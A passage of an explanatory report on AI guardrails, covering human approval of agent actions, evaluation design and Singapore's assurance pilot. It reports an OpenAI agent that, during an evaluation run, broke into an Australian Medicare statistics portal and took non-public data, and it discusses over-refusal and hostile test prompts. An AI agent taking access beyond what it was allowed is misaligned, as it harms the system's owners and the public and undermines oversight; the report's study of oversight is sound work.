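 Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and the article gives no figure for how many harmless prompts the testers refused.

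### What users approve in practice

Anthropic's usage data support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many approve by reflex. However, it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of those.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. They can clearly push back, but people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another design, so the two rates do not measure the same kind of attention. The settings data are more informative. A developer can turn off permission prompts in seconds, and 25% of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips them altogether.

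Anthropic then looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

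These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Anthropic does not publish the real counts, but suppose each mode had 10 seriously harmful sessions and the systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automatic ones. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the number of seriously harmful sessions was the same. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

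The grading is another weak point because the grading model, like the classifier, had to judge whether the user had consented. Most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined in March were mistakes about consent. If the grading model made the same mistakes, it would have counted some of the classifier's misses as actions the user had requested, and auto mode would look safer than it was.

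Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is consistent with its results, which compare the classifier with typical users working through a stream of prompts, not with an engineer carefully checking one database migration.

### Independent studies of human oversight

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found people to be much better reviewers than Anthropic found them to be, though still unreliable. In this study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks they had set it, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

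Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let through 94.1% of the necessary actions, a false positive rate of about 6%. Nothing real was at stake here either, which suggests that low stakes alone do not explain the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Other differences between the tasks probably matter more. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third were for overreach. Anthropic's testers saw commands, and only one prompt in the session was a planted danger.

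Some of the approvals in Yan's study may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 participants in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68% of the overreach.

For another group, a model approved eight safe actions itself and passed the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven cases of overreach, which participants should have refused, but they still approved 46.1% of them. Sending people fewer, better-chosen cases does not guarantee better decisions. The prompts described each action without recommending an answer, so explaining why the model had not approved the action itself might have worked better.

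A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a participant's approval. Yet participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs, so a deployer learns little about what its reviewers catch by asking whether they feel in control. Yan filled part of the third group by direct assignment instead of at random, so comparisons with it are less reliable than the comparison between the other two.

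*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, helps explain why approval is weak. In the survey, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote and 67% among everyone else, a difference small enough to be chance.

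Their results are also discouraging for staff training, because they don't support the idea that warning people about risks is enough. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Knowing about the danger probably does not make people careless. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and face more prompts, although the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of the seven action types. The data are self-reported, and the sample was not meant to be representative.

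Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of changes to a file, were less likely to carelessly approve four types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. The study cannot show that inspecting diffs caused this difference, but a causal link is plausible because a diff gives the reviewer something specific to check.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of another 115. How closely they examined a request depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the consequences of the action and how much time they had. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may reflect fatigue. This warning applies to any product that offers a "don't ask again" button after many prompts.

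Their participants also supervised agents by setting limits beforehand, watching the work as it happened and reviewing it afterwards. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watched an agent's output and stepped in when necessary. A study of approval prompts does not measure this oversight, so people may contribute more to safety than their approval clicks suggest.

Suppose a supervisor at the energy supplier receives 3,000 repeat credits a month for approval, 60 of which break the written rule. The supervisor would stop about 8 of the 60 at the rate of Anthropic's testers, and about 36 at the rate of Yan's participants. Neither rate would carry over exactly to credits, but the supplier can influence which rate it gets closer to, for instance by having software approve the routine requests and by showing the supervisor the bill next to the credit. It can also measure its own rate by slipping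 a few bad requests into the queue, as Anthropic's vendor did.

### Incident reporting and the Medicare portal

Incident reporting is meant to limit the harm after other guardrails have failed. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not hear about it until September. The agent was running in an internal training and evaluation exercise, not in production, but a deployer would rely on the same kind of reporting chain.

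According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament, the agent's task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) lists four public bodies whose websites or systems were involved. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

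| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the Prime Minister's office | 92 |

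OpenAI did not notice the breach for about 54 days, and found it only when it went back through billions of training and evaluation runs. Its staff then knew what had happened and could have sent a short warning the same day, but they took another 29 days. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account. The company now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting for the full facts is understandable, but the portal still had the weakness that the agent had exploited, and someone with worse intentions could have found it too.

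The email then went to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The email took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Still, about 83 of the 92 days passed before OpenAI sent anything.

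OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cyber security incidents. A review by government agencies also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop harmful conduct by a model they developed. In November it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any existing Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

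A duty to notify would mainly affect the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email. It would have less effect on the 54 days before the discovery unless the law also required companies to look for problems, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. The proposed offence might give companies a reason to look. Neither measure would have made anyone at Services Australia open the email sooner. That would have required a monitored channel for urgent reports and someone on duty to read them.

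## Where the line between technical and non-technical guardrails falls

Many guardrails are partly technical and partly non-technical. An approval button, for example, is software, but it prevents a wrongful credit only if the person clicking it has read the request.

### The test and its rivals

A guardrail is technical if it acts on a case even when nobody chooses to comply. If every employee and customer ignored the measures for a day, the energy supplier's credit tool would still refuse a £60 credit, but a data protection policy would have no effect. A technical guardrail can still make mistakes. For example, a classifier that misses one bad answer in ten is technical because it scores every answer without anyone's help.

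A simpler test is whether the measure is made of code. This usually gives the same result, but a pop-up reminding an adviser to offer a payment plan is code, and it has no effect if the adviser closes it. Another test is whether the measure acts before or after the output. This test shows whether the measure can prevent harm or only limit it, but it groups an automatic filter with a supervisor who reads replies before they go out.

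NIST's *SP 800-53, Rev. 5*, a US catalogue of security and privacy controls, draws almost the same line as the compliance test. It marks a control "S" if a system typically implements it by technical means, "O" if a person typically does so by non-technical means, and "O/S" if either or both can. Dual authorization, which needs two people's approval, is marked S, presumably because the system blocks the action until both approve. Human reviews are marked O/S. NIST calls these marks notional because organisations can build the same control in different ways, so a deployer has to look at what it built.

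*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, has a category called "both" for guardrails that combine technical and non-technical parts, such as a safety policy and the technical controls that enforce it. Listing the policy and the controls separately is more useful because either can fail while the other works.

### Hard cases

| Measure | Does it act if nobody chooses to comply? | Is it code? | When does it act? | Result |
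|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt saying "do not disclose" | Yes, unreliably | No, plain language | Before the output | Technical but weak |
| Model trained to refuse | Yes, unreliably | No, trained parameters | While the model produces the output | Technical |
| Approval button | The lock does, the judgment does not | Partly | Before the action | Mixed |
| Credit rule turned into code | Yes, for the part in code | Yes | Before the credit | Technical, with a remainder for staff |
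| Word list that hands a distressed user to a person | The transfer does, the help does not | Partly | Usually before the reply | Mixed |
| Terms of service enforced by closing accounts | The terms do not, automatic closure does | Partly | Mostly after the output | Depends on who closes the account |

The system prompt is the most disputed case. Software sends it with every request, whatever the staff do, so it passes the test. But dxw, a digital agency, objects in *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?* (2026) that such an instruction "doesn't enforce a hard stop". Anthropic likewise advises in *Steering Claude Code* (2026) that "an instruction is the wrong tool" for anything that must never happen, because the model can fail to follow it in a long session, in an ambiguous situation or after reading text an attacker has planted.

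Anthropic adds that a "real guardrail" has to be deterministic, and recommends permissions and hooks (actions that Claude Code triggers automatically at set points). That standard is stricter than the test used here and would exclude every trained classifier. It would also exclude some of Anthropic's own hooks. All five types of hook start automatically, but two of them rely on a model's judgment, so their results can vary.

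A system prompt could also be seen as a staff policy written for a machine. The practical difference is that the supplier can run the same prompt against 10,000 test conversations overnight and count the disclosures, which it cannot do with its call-centre staff.

A model's trained refusals are technical for the same reason, though they don't fit the rival tests well. Nobody wrote them as code, and they act neither before nor after the output. Training, like data cleaning, takes place before the system goes into use, but evaluators can observe the resulting refusals case by case.

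The approval button remains partly technical and partly non-technical. The system blocks every credit until a supervisor approves it, and that block is technical. Which credits get approved depends on the supervisor's attention, which is non-technical. A small design change can move the line. If requests are approved automatically after 24 hours, a credit is blocked only if the supervisor notices it and rejects it in time, so the block also depends on the supervisor's attention.

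The word list is also still partly technical and partly non-technical, because its purpose is to get a human response. If nobody is on shift at 3 a.m., the software can still recognise the phrase and transfer the user, but no one will answer. An automatic message with a crisis line's number would be a technical guardrail, but it would supplement the human response rather than replace it.

The technical and non-technical parts of terms of service are easier to separate. The written ban is non-technical and works only on users who obey it. Closing an account is technical if software does it after three confirmed violations, and non-technical if an employee decides. NIST makes a similar distinction, marking the disabling of accounts S (implemented by the system) and the disabling of accounts for high-risk individuals O (implemented by the organization). In either case, closing an account prevents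 further abuse but cannot take back an answer the user already has.

### Turning a written rule into code

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, sets out a method for deciding which written rules software can enforce. The designer first rewrites the rule as a list of seven elements:

κ = ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, φ, δ, ε, *o*⟩

The supplier's credit rule might look like this:

| Element | Meaning | Credit rule |
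|---|---|---|
| *a* | Who or what acts | The assistant |
| *x* | The type of action | Granting a credit |
| *r* | What the action affects | The customer's account |
| φ | The condition | At most £50, and the billing records show a double charge |
| δ | The decision | Allow, refuse or send to a clerk |
| ε | The evidence to keep | A log of the request, the check and the result |
| *o* | The accountable owner | The head of customer service |

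The designer then asks whether the rule suits automatic enforcement. Under Koch's criteria, a rule is better suited if it is precise, needs little social or ethical judgment and depends on information the software can read before the action. Automatic enforcement also makes more sense when mistakes are hard to undo, a later review would come too late and the software can clearly log what it did. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, "only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" suits automatic enforcement, and so does requiring human approval above €5,000. A requirement that supplier rankings be fair and open to challenge does not, and Koch assigns it to careful design, audits and human review. Koch has not yet tested this proposed method on real deployments.

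Even a suitable rule can lose some of its meaning when a programmer turns it into code. Suppose the supplier's written rule grants a credit "when our mistake has cost the customer money", and the programmer codes this as "when the same charge appears twice". The software would then refuse a credit to a customer whom the supplier put on the wrong tariff, although the written rule grants one. The program could pass every test of its specification and still fail to meet the supplier's second stated goal, that credits follow the written rule. Koch calls the missing quality "policy fidelity". The supplier could have a clerk handle requests that don't fit the coded condition, but that part of the rule would then be non-technical again.

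### Why keep the distinction

Technical and non-technical guardrails fail in different ways. A bug in a fixed rule affects every matching case until someone repairs it, and a classifier tends to miss particular kinds of phrasing. People get tired, hurry or lack the authority to refuse, and their performance can drop within a single session, as seems to have happened with Anthropic's testers.

These failures need different evidence. The supplier can test the credit limit with requests for £50.00 and £50.01, and a classifier with a labelled sample. To test a supervisor, the supplier must add bad requests to the queue on ordinary shifts, including busy ones, and repeat this as staff change. Successful tests of the approval button's code would not show whether supervisors read the requests. The University of York, whose Centre for Assuring Autonomy studies the safety of AI systems, therefore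 asks for assurance of "the effectiveness and reliability of the human controls" as well as of the system.

A safety claim therefore has to specify which kind of guardrail it rests on. Suppose the supplier claims that at most one approved repeat credit in 200 breaks the written rule. Of the 3,000 requests a month, 60 break the rule, so for the claim to be true, supervisors would have to stop about 46 of those 60. Neither the participants in Yan's study nor Anthropic's testers were that reliable. If supervisors did no better than either group, the claim would be false even if the button always worked.

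Every guardrail is partly social, which is a reason to doubt the line between technical and non-technical ones. Someone chose the £50 limit, wrote the code and can change both. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that "the technical side of AI safety cannot be considered in isolation", and they want the social, ethical and engineering evidence brought together in one argument.

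That is a good reason to consider both kinds of guardrail together, but it does not make them the same. The test concerns what happens when a case arrives, and a technical guardrail can work at that point without anyone acting, just as a locked door stays locked at night even though people fitted the lock and control the keys. The objection does show that evidence about a technical guardrail is incomplete without evidence about who can alter it. For example, Anthropic's managed settings let an administrator impose rules on Claude Code that individual users cannot override. The organisation still has to rely on the administrator, though no longer on each user, to leave those rules alone.

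### The York critique and the hierarchy of controls

McDermid, Clegg, Jia and Habli, safety researchers at the University of York, criticised the guardrail metaphor in their white paper *AI Guardrails: concepts, models and methods*. Announcing the paper on 20 December 2024, the university asked whether "guardrails" was too simplistic a way to think about controlling AI risks and whether safety engineering could offer something more specific (*New white paper*, 2024).

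Staff at dxw had a similar argument in 2026 about whether to stop using the word "guardrail". Those who wanted to drop it said that road barriers are fairly predictable and it is usually clear where one has failed, whereas an AI guardrail may be a request in a prompt, with an unknown chance of failure. Their colleagues replied that road barriers also corrode and break, and that the word is too common to replace. Both sides agreed that clients need to hear about the limits of guardrails. The word probably does little harm if deployers also say which kind of guardrail they mean and how often it fails.

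The York authors divide controls into those inside the model and those outside it. Controls outside the model can be technical or non-technical. In a medical example from Habli and colleagues, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might suggest a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high. Developers can penalise such recommendations during training, which is a technical control inside the model. A separate program that reads the patient's blood pressure and blocks the recommendation is a technical control outside the model, and a doctor's review is a non-technical one.

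The white paper also ranks controls on five levels, with examples involving a drone, patient triage, pathology and sepsis. The idea of ranking controls comes from workplace safety. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US public health agency, gives the standard five levels, here applied to the energy supplier:

| Level, most effective first | In a workplace | At the energy supplier |
|---|---|---|
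| Elimination | Remove the hazard | The assistant cannot grant credits |
| Substitution | Use something safer | Prewritten tariff answers replace generated ones |
| Engineering controls | Put a barrier between hazard and worker | The credit tool refuses anything above £50 |
| Administrative controls | Change how people work | A supervisor approves repeat credits |
| Personal protective equipment | Workers wear protection | Customers are told to check answers against their bill |

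CDC prefers the top three levels because they work "without significant human interaction", while the bottom two need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. That criterion is close to the test for a technical guardrail. The ranking also draws attention to the option of removing a risky function instead of guarding it, which people can overlook when they talk about guardrails.

However, the order is only a general guide, and it suits AI less well than machinery. A steel cover over a saw blade stops nearly every hand, but a classifier may miss half the cases it is meant to catch. A careful reviewer with enough time could then be a better control than the classifier, despite ranking lower.

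The right control also depends on where a system is used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. The robot needs force limits around frail residents, while in a factory the most important control may be the ability to switch off its autonomy before maintenance. The force limits are technical. Switching off autonomy is non-technical if a worker has to remember to do it, but technical if opening the safety gate does it automatically.

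### Whether policy and law control anything

According to the York paper, policy can urge people to behave well and law can provide redress afterwards, but neither offers practical control. This is largely right for a single output. If the assistant is about to disclose a customer's address, the threat of a fine does not block the message.

People set the limits, thresholds and owners that technical controls depend on. The £50 limit comes from a credit rule that managers wrote, and a filter's threshold depends on how many good conversations someone decided to block to stop a bad one. People also mostly have to decide who should have the permissions that software enforces. NIST's catalogue has 11 current entries on least privilege, the principle that people and programs should get only the access they need, and marks seven as organisational and three as technical. Of its 31 current entries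 on controlling the flow of information, 25 are marked as technical and only one as organisational.

Law can also exert practical control over a whole system. Italy's data protection authority did this in 2023 when it temporarily restricted ChatGPT, going beyond urging OpenAI to behave or compensate users afterwards. But such an order stops good answers along with bad ones, and a regulator could hardly use it to correct one wrong credit.

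Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) found in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* that published advice consists mostly of non-technical measures. They collected 831 measures from 13 frameworks and classed only 101, or 12%, as technical and security controls. The remaining 88% are not all non-technical guardrails, because they include testing and some technical systems. The count also doesn't measure which measures work. A deployer that followed all this advice could still have many owners, policies and reports but no software that blocks a £60 credit.

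## How evaluations test accuracy and agreement with stated goals

A deployer can have every recommended guardrail in place and still not know how often its system goes wrong. It can find out by running an evaluation, which is a planned measurement of a system's outputs against a stated criterion. For example, the energy supplier could check 5,000 of its assistant's answers about tariffs.

### Evaluations, guardrails, monitoring and audits

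A guardrail acts on a single case, for instance by blocking a reply before the customer sees it, whereas an evaluation summarizes many cases in a figure without changing any of them. If a supplier finds mistakes in 2% of its system's test answers, its customers are no safer until somebody acts on the result.

Monitoring covers real customers' questions once a system is in use, but usually nobody has written down the right answers beforehand. An audit checks whether an organisation followed a rule, a standard or its own procedures, mostly by reviewing records. An auditor could correctly report that the supplier ran every test its policy requires, even if the assistant failed half of them.

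Organisations use "testing" and "evaluation" differently. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) uses "testing" for the whole system, including its infrastructure and interfaces, and "evaluation" for the AI model only. The working definition of evaluation includes both, since customers receive the output of the whole system.

The same software can often serve as a guardrail or an evaluator, but it may be good enough for only one of these jobs. Suppose the supplier has a language-model judge that catches 80% of wrong answers, clears 97% of right ones and takes eight seconds per verdict. It is usable as an evaluator because it can check 5,000 answers overnight, and the supplier can adjust the total number of wrong answers for the judge's known error rates. As a guardrail, it would add eight seconds to every reply. If it had the same error rates on whole conversations, it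 would also wrongly block 5,940 of the 198,000 good ones each month and let through 400 of the 2,000 bad ones. A statistical correction wouldn't prevent these errors, because it adjusts the total without identifying which verdicts were wrong.

It is also a mistake to score a system with its own guardrail. If the supplier ran its delivered answers through the same filter again, it would find no problems, even though the filter had missed 200 bad conversations a month.

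### Accuracy and agreement with goals

An answer is accurate if what it states is true. Only the first of the supplier's four stated goals, that answers match the tariff documents, is mainly about accuracy. An answer can therefore be true and unacceptable, or pleasant and permitted but false. These replies are invented:

| Customer's question | Assistant's reply | Accurate? | Stated goal broken |
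|---|---|---|---|
| Why is my bill higher than next door's? | Number 14 paid £61 in March because they use less gas. | Yes | No customer's data reaches another customer |
| What do I pay per unit? | A polite answer giving 24.7p, when the tariff document says 27.4p | No | Answers match the tariff documents |
| When does my fixed tariff end? | Sorry, I can't help with that. (The date is in the documents.) | Nothing to check | None |

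A test that checked only facts would pass the reply about number 14, and a test that checked only tone and permissions would pass the wrong price. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, reports a real disclosure like the one about number 14. Meta's Muse agent gave out a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address, which was presumably correct, and arranged for a buyer to turn up without the seller's knowledge.

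The refusal shows a gap in the supplier's goals, which don't require the assistant to answer a tariff question when its documents contain the answer. The assistant could refuse all such questions without breaking a goal. The supplier should add this requirement to its first goal, or at least count refusals separately.

Making a system more accurate can make another goal harder to meet. The AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025) describes a test in which connecting an internal chatbot to company documents improved its answers but also gave it more confidential material that it could leak. The energy supplier faces the same tradeoff when it connects its assistant to billing records.

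Accuracy has several parts. Resaro, a company that tests AI systems, examined a question-and-answer tool that the Singapore Academy of Law built for legal research. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* concludes that checking whether answers were correct was not enough. The company also had to check whether they stuck to their sources, cited them properly and left out nothing important. For example, the supplier's assistant may be correct when it tells a customer that she can leave her tariff early, but the answer is incomplete if it doesn't mention the £75 exit fee.

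### From a vague goal to a criterion

The fourth goal, that anyone who says they cannot pay goes through to a person, looks clear until two assessors have to apply it. One may count "I'll have to leave this one till next month" and the other may not. The supplier could give them a written criterion:

- A conversation counts if the customer says they cannot pay all or part of a bill by its due date, or that paying would mean going without food, heating or another essential.
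- A request to pay later does not count unless the customer gives lack of money as the reason.
- The assistant passes if it starts a transfer in its next reply and the log shows that the conversation reached the advisers' queue.
- The assessor copies out the sentence that decided the matter.

This settles the example, but the measure will miss some customers who hint at hardship without mentioning money. The supplier may decide that it wants a wider criterion, and it can now make that choice knowing whom the narrower one leaves out.

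To find out whether the wording works, two assessors can independently label the same 200 conversations about payment. The results here are invented, and assume that each assessor accounts for half of the conversations that only one of them counted:

| Wording | Both count it | Only one counts it | Neither counts it | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original goal | 20 | 24 | 156 | 88% | 0.55 |
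| Written criterion | 34 | 6 | 160 | 97% | 0.90 |

The 88% looks respectable, but it comes mostly from conversations that were obviously not about hardship. Of the 44 that at least one assessor counted, they agreed on only 20. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each handed out labels at random, at their usual rates:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

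A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Test questions need to be written as carefully as the criterion. Resaro found that a small change in how a legal question was framed could change the right answer, so each question had to include enough context to have only one right answer. For example, "What do I pay per unit?" has no single right answer unless the test specifies the tariff, the region and the date.

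### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

The AI Verify Foundation and its parent, the regulator IMDA, launched a pilot that by May 2025 had paired 17 builders or deployers of generative AI applications with 16 testing firms. Nine of the applications were in full production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was in testing. Twelve were for an organisation's own staff, and 12 had a person in the loop. Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

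The organisers did not ask to see the test results, according to the AI Verify Foundation. The pilot is therefore good evidence of how testers work and almost no evidence of how well the applications performed. It led to four recommendations:

1. Test the risks that matter for the particular use.
2. Expect to have to create suitable test data.
3. Check intermediate steps as well as the final output.
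4. Use language models as judges, but carefully.

The organisers turned the pilot into a permanent sandbox in July 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) explains that the results are again confidential to the deployer and the tester. Participants mostly publish material about method, such as Resaro's lessons from legal research.

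### Choosing risks and metrics

The AI Verify Foundation's *Risk Assessment and Test Design* divides test design into four choices: the risk, the metric, the test data and the evaluator.

Deployers in the pilot worried most about applications being wrong. Testers looked for inaccurate or incomplete outputs in 15 of the 17 applications, for breaches of industry or company rules in nine, and for unsafe content in nine. Only three tests covered inappropriate disclosure of data, which the energy supplier would rank among its main concerns. Some deployers chose what to test by narrowing down a full catalogue of AI risks, while others started from what would harm them or their customers. The first approach is easier to defend to a regulator, but the second is quicker. The deployers of both public-facing chatbots that the foundation gives as examples used the second.

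Assure.ai, the pilot's closest match to the energy supplier, is a customer-service chatbot that answers questions about accounts and bills. Fourtitude.ai, which builds IT systems for other organisations, developed it for clients such as utilities and public bodies. Fourtitude.ai listed accuracy among its priorities, but according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025), the pilot tested only general safety and how the chatbot handled racial, religious and cultural topics. AIDX, the testing firm, applied ten attack methods to 68 prompts from Fourtitude.ai, producing 680 hostile test cases. Because these tests did not cover accuracy, a utility could not conclude from the results that the chatbot quotes bills correctly.

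AIDX also ran the same cases on the underlying model without the application around it. This was useful because the share of attacks that succeed is hard to interpret without a baseline.

The metric expresses the chosen risk as a number, and a safety metric can give a useless system a high score. When PRISM Eval tested AskMax, Changi Airport's chatbot, it scored replies to hostile prompts from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and counted a 3 or 4 as a failure. As with NVIDIA's detection rates, a system that refused everything would have earned a perfect score. The AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes how a second firm, Guardrails AI, tested the chatbot for over-refusal, invented facts and toxic speech. The firm measured over-refusal as the share of refused requests that fell within the chatbot's job and that its documents could answer.

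Accuracy scores can count refusals as errors. The AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025) describes a test of a multinational insurer's public chatbot, which gives advice on safe driving. The testing firm, Verify AI, could see only the chatbot's replies. It used one language model to write questions from the roughly 200-page document behind the chatbot, and another to judge the answers. Many of the replies counted as errors turned out to be refusals of reasonable questions. If a chatbot scores 80% on such a test, the other 20% could be bad driving advice or refusals. An engineer would tackle bad advice by improving the document search, and refusals by loosening a guardrail.

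Ready-made metrics can be ambiguous too. The AI Verify Foundation's *Lessons learnt* warns that "faithfulness" can mean either that the source documents support an answer or merely that they do not contradict it. Suppose the energy supplier's assistant says that prices will rise in October, and the tariff documents don't mention October. The answer passes under only the second definition.

### Choosing test data

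Thirteen of the 17 participants had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. They used four sources, often more than one at a time. The examples and weaknesses in this table apply to the energy supplier:

| Source | Applications in the pilot | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated unusual cases | 10 | A model plays a customer who has moved house twice in a month | Real customers may write differently |
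| Data specific to the use | 9 | Past billing questions, with answers checked by staff | Contains few rare problems |
| Deliberate attacks | 7 | A tester poses as a neighbour and asks for a bill | Does not show how often ordinary conversations go wrong |
| Standard benchmarks | 5 | A public set of offensive prompts | Contains none of the supplier's tariffs |

A test set can also miss whole groups of customers. When Vulcan tested the manufacturer's chatbot, it found that guardrails that work in English can fail in Chinese. It later tested an internal insurance assistant in English, Thai, a mix of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters, according to the AI Verify Foundation.

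Rare failures need far more test cases than people tend to expect, and testing firms can get this wrong as well. Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, writes in the pilot's report that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes approximately 10,000 prompts. If each prompt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of seeing even one failure in 10,000 prompts is

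1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

Testers would need about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing such a failure. Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred, which would give them about a 3% chance.

### Choosing an evaluator

Once the assistant has answered the test questions, the supplier needs an evaluator: a person, rule or model that scores each answer. Testers in the pilot relied most on human reviewers and language-model judges, each in 13 or 14 of the 17 applications. (The text of the report and its table give different counts.)

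Human experts can interpret ambiguous messages and notice problems that nobody thought to include in the criterion, but they are slow, get tired and disagree with each other. Assessing 5,000 answers at three minutes each would take one person 250 hours, or just under seven working weeks. This is expensive, particularly if the supplier wants to repeat it after every change, but it is possible. Leigh Bates, a partner at PwC, which has developed its own judging tools, overstates the difficulty in the pilot's report by describing it as "nearly impossible and impractical" to get statistically meaningful results from human assessment.

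A fixed rule can extract the price from an answer and compare it with the tariff document. It produces the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run. It would probably fail on an answer such as "a little over 27p", and it cannot be used to judge whether a customer is in hardship.

Text-similarity scores compare an answer with a reference answer. The simplest kind counts shared words, which can be badly misleading. If the reference is "The unit rate is 27.4p until 31 March", the wrong answer "The unit rate is 24.7p until 31 March" shares seven of its eight words. The correct answer "Until April you pay 27.4p for each unit" shares only three. Scores based on meaning handle rewording better, but two sentences that differ by one digit may still score as nearly identical. Similarity is more useful for checking consistency. For example, the test of Standard Chartered's email generator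 compared drafts it had generated from the same inputs. Even then, the drafts could all contain the same mistake.

A language-model judge can interpret inexact answers such as "a little over 27p", apply a written criterion and read thousands of answers in a night. However, its verdicts depend heavily on how its instructions are worded, and it is often hard to tell why it reached them. Bates also warns of bias when the judge and the application use the same model or related ones, although PwC had not observed this in its own work.

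The pilot's testers did not trust these judges without checking them. Verify AI found them "viable but unreliable without additional safeguards" and had human assessors check them. At Changi Airport, Guardrails AI adjusted its judges three or four times before they matched the criteria it had discussed with the airport. Its judge for invented facts split each reply into claims and checked each one against the airport's documents, which is a narrower and probably easier task than rating a whole reply. People then reviewed a sample of the verdicts.

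Researchers are also building judges for customer support. The University of Groningen's *New framework verifies AI generated chatbot answers* describes one that uses internal documentation from the company AFAS. It could save AFAS up to 15,000 working hours a year on simple yes-or-no questions and requests for instructions. Whether those savings are worthwhile depends on how many wrong answers the judge would pass.

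### Checking the steps behind an answer

Changi General Hospital in Singapore built an application that summarises a patient's colonoscopy and tissue test reports and recommends follow-up according to US guidelines. The hospital had been scoring the summaries with an off-the-shelf metric and wanted to know whether it could rely on the score. Such a metric may give every fact equal weight, although a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless.

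SoftServe, the testing firm, used about 100 past reports for which experts had established the correct facts and recommendation. The hospital changed the application's instructions so that the application listed eight key facts separately, and a program compared each one with the experts' version. Another check compared the application's recommendation with the experts'. SoftServe also turned the guidelines into code that works out which recommendation should follow from a given set of facts.

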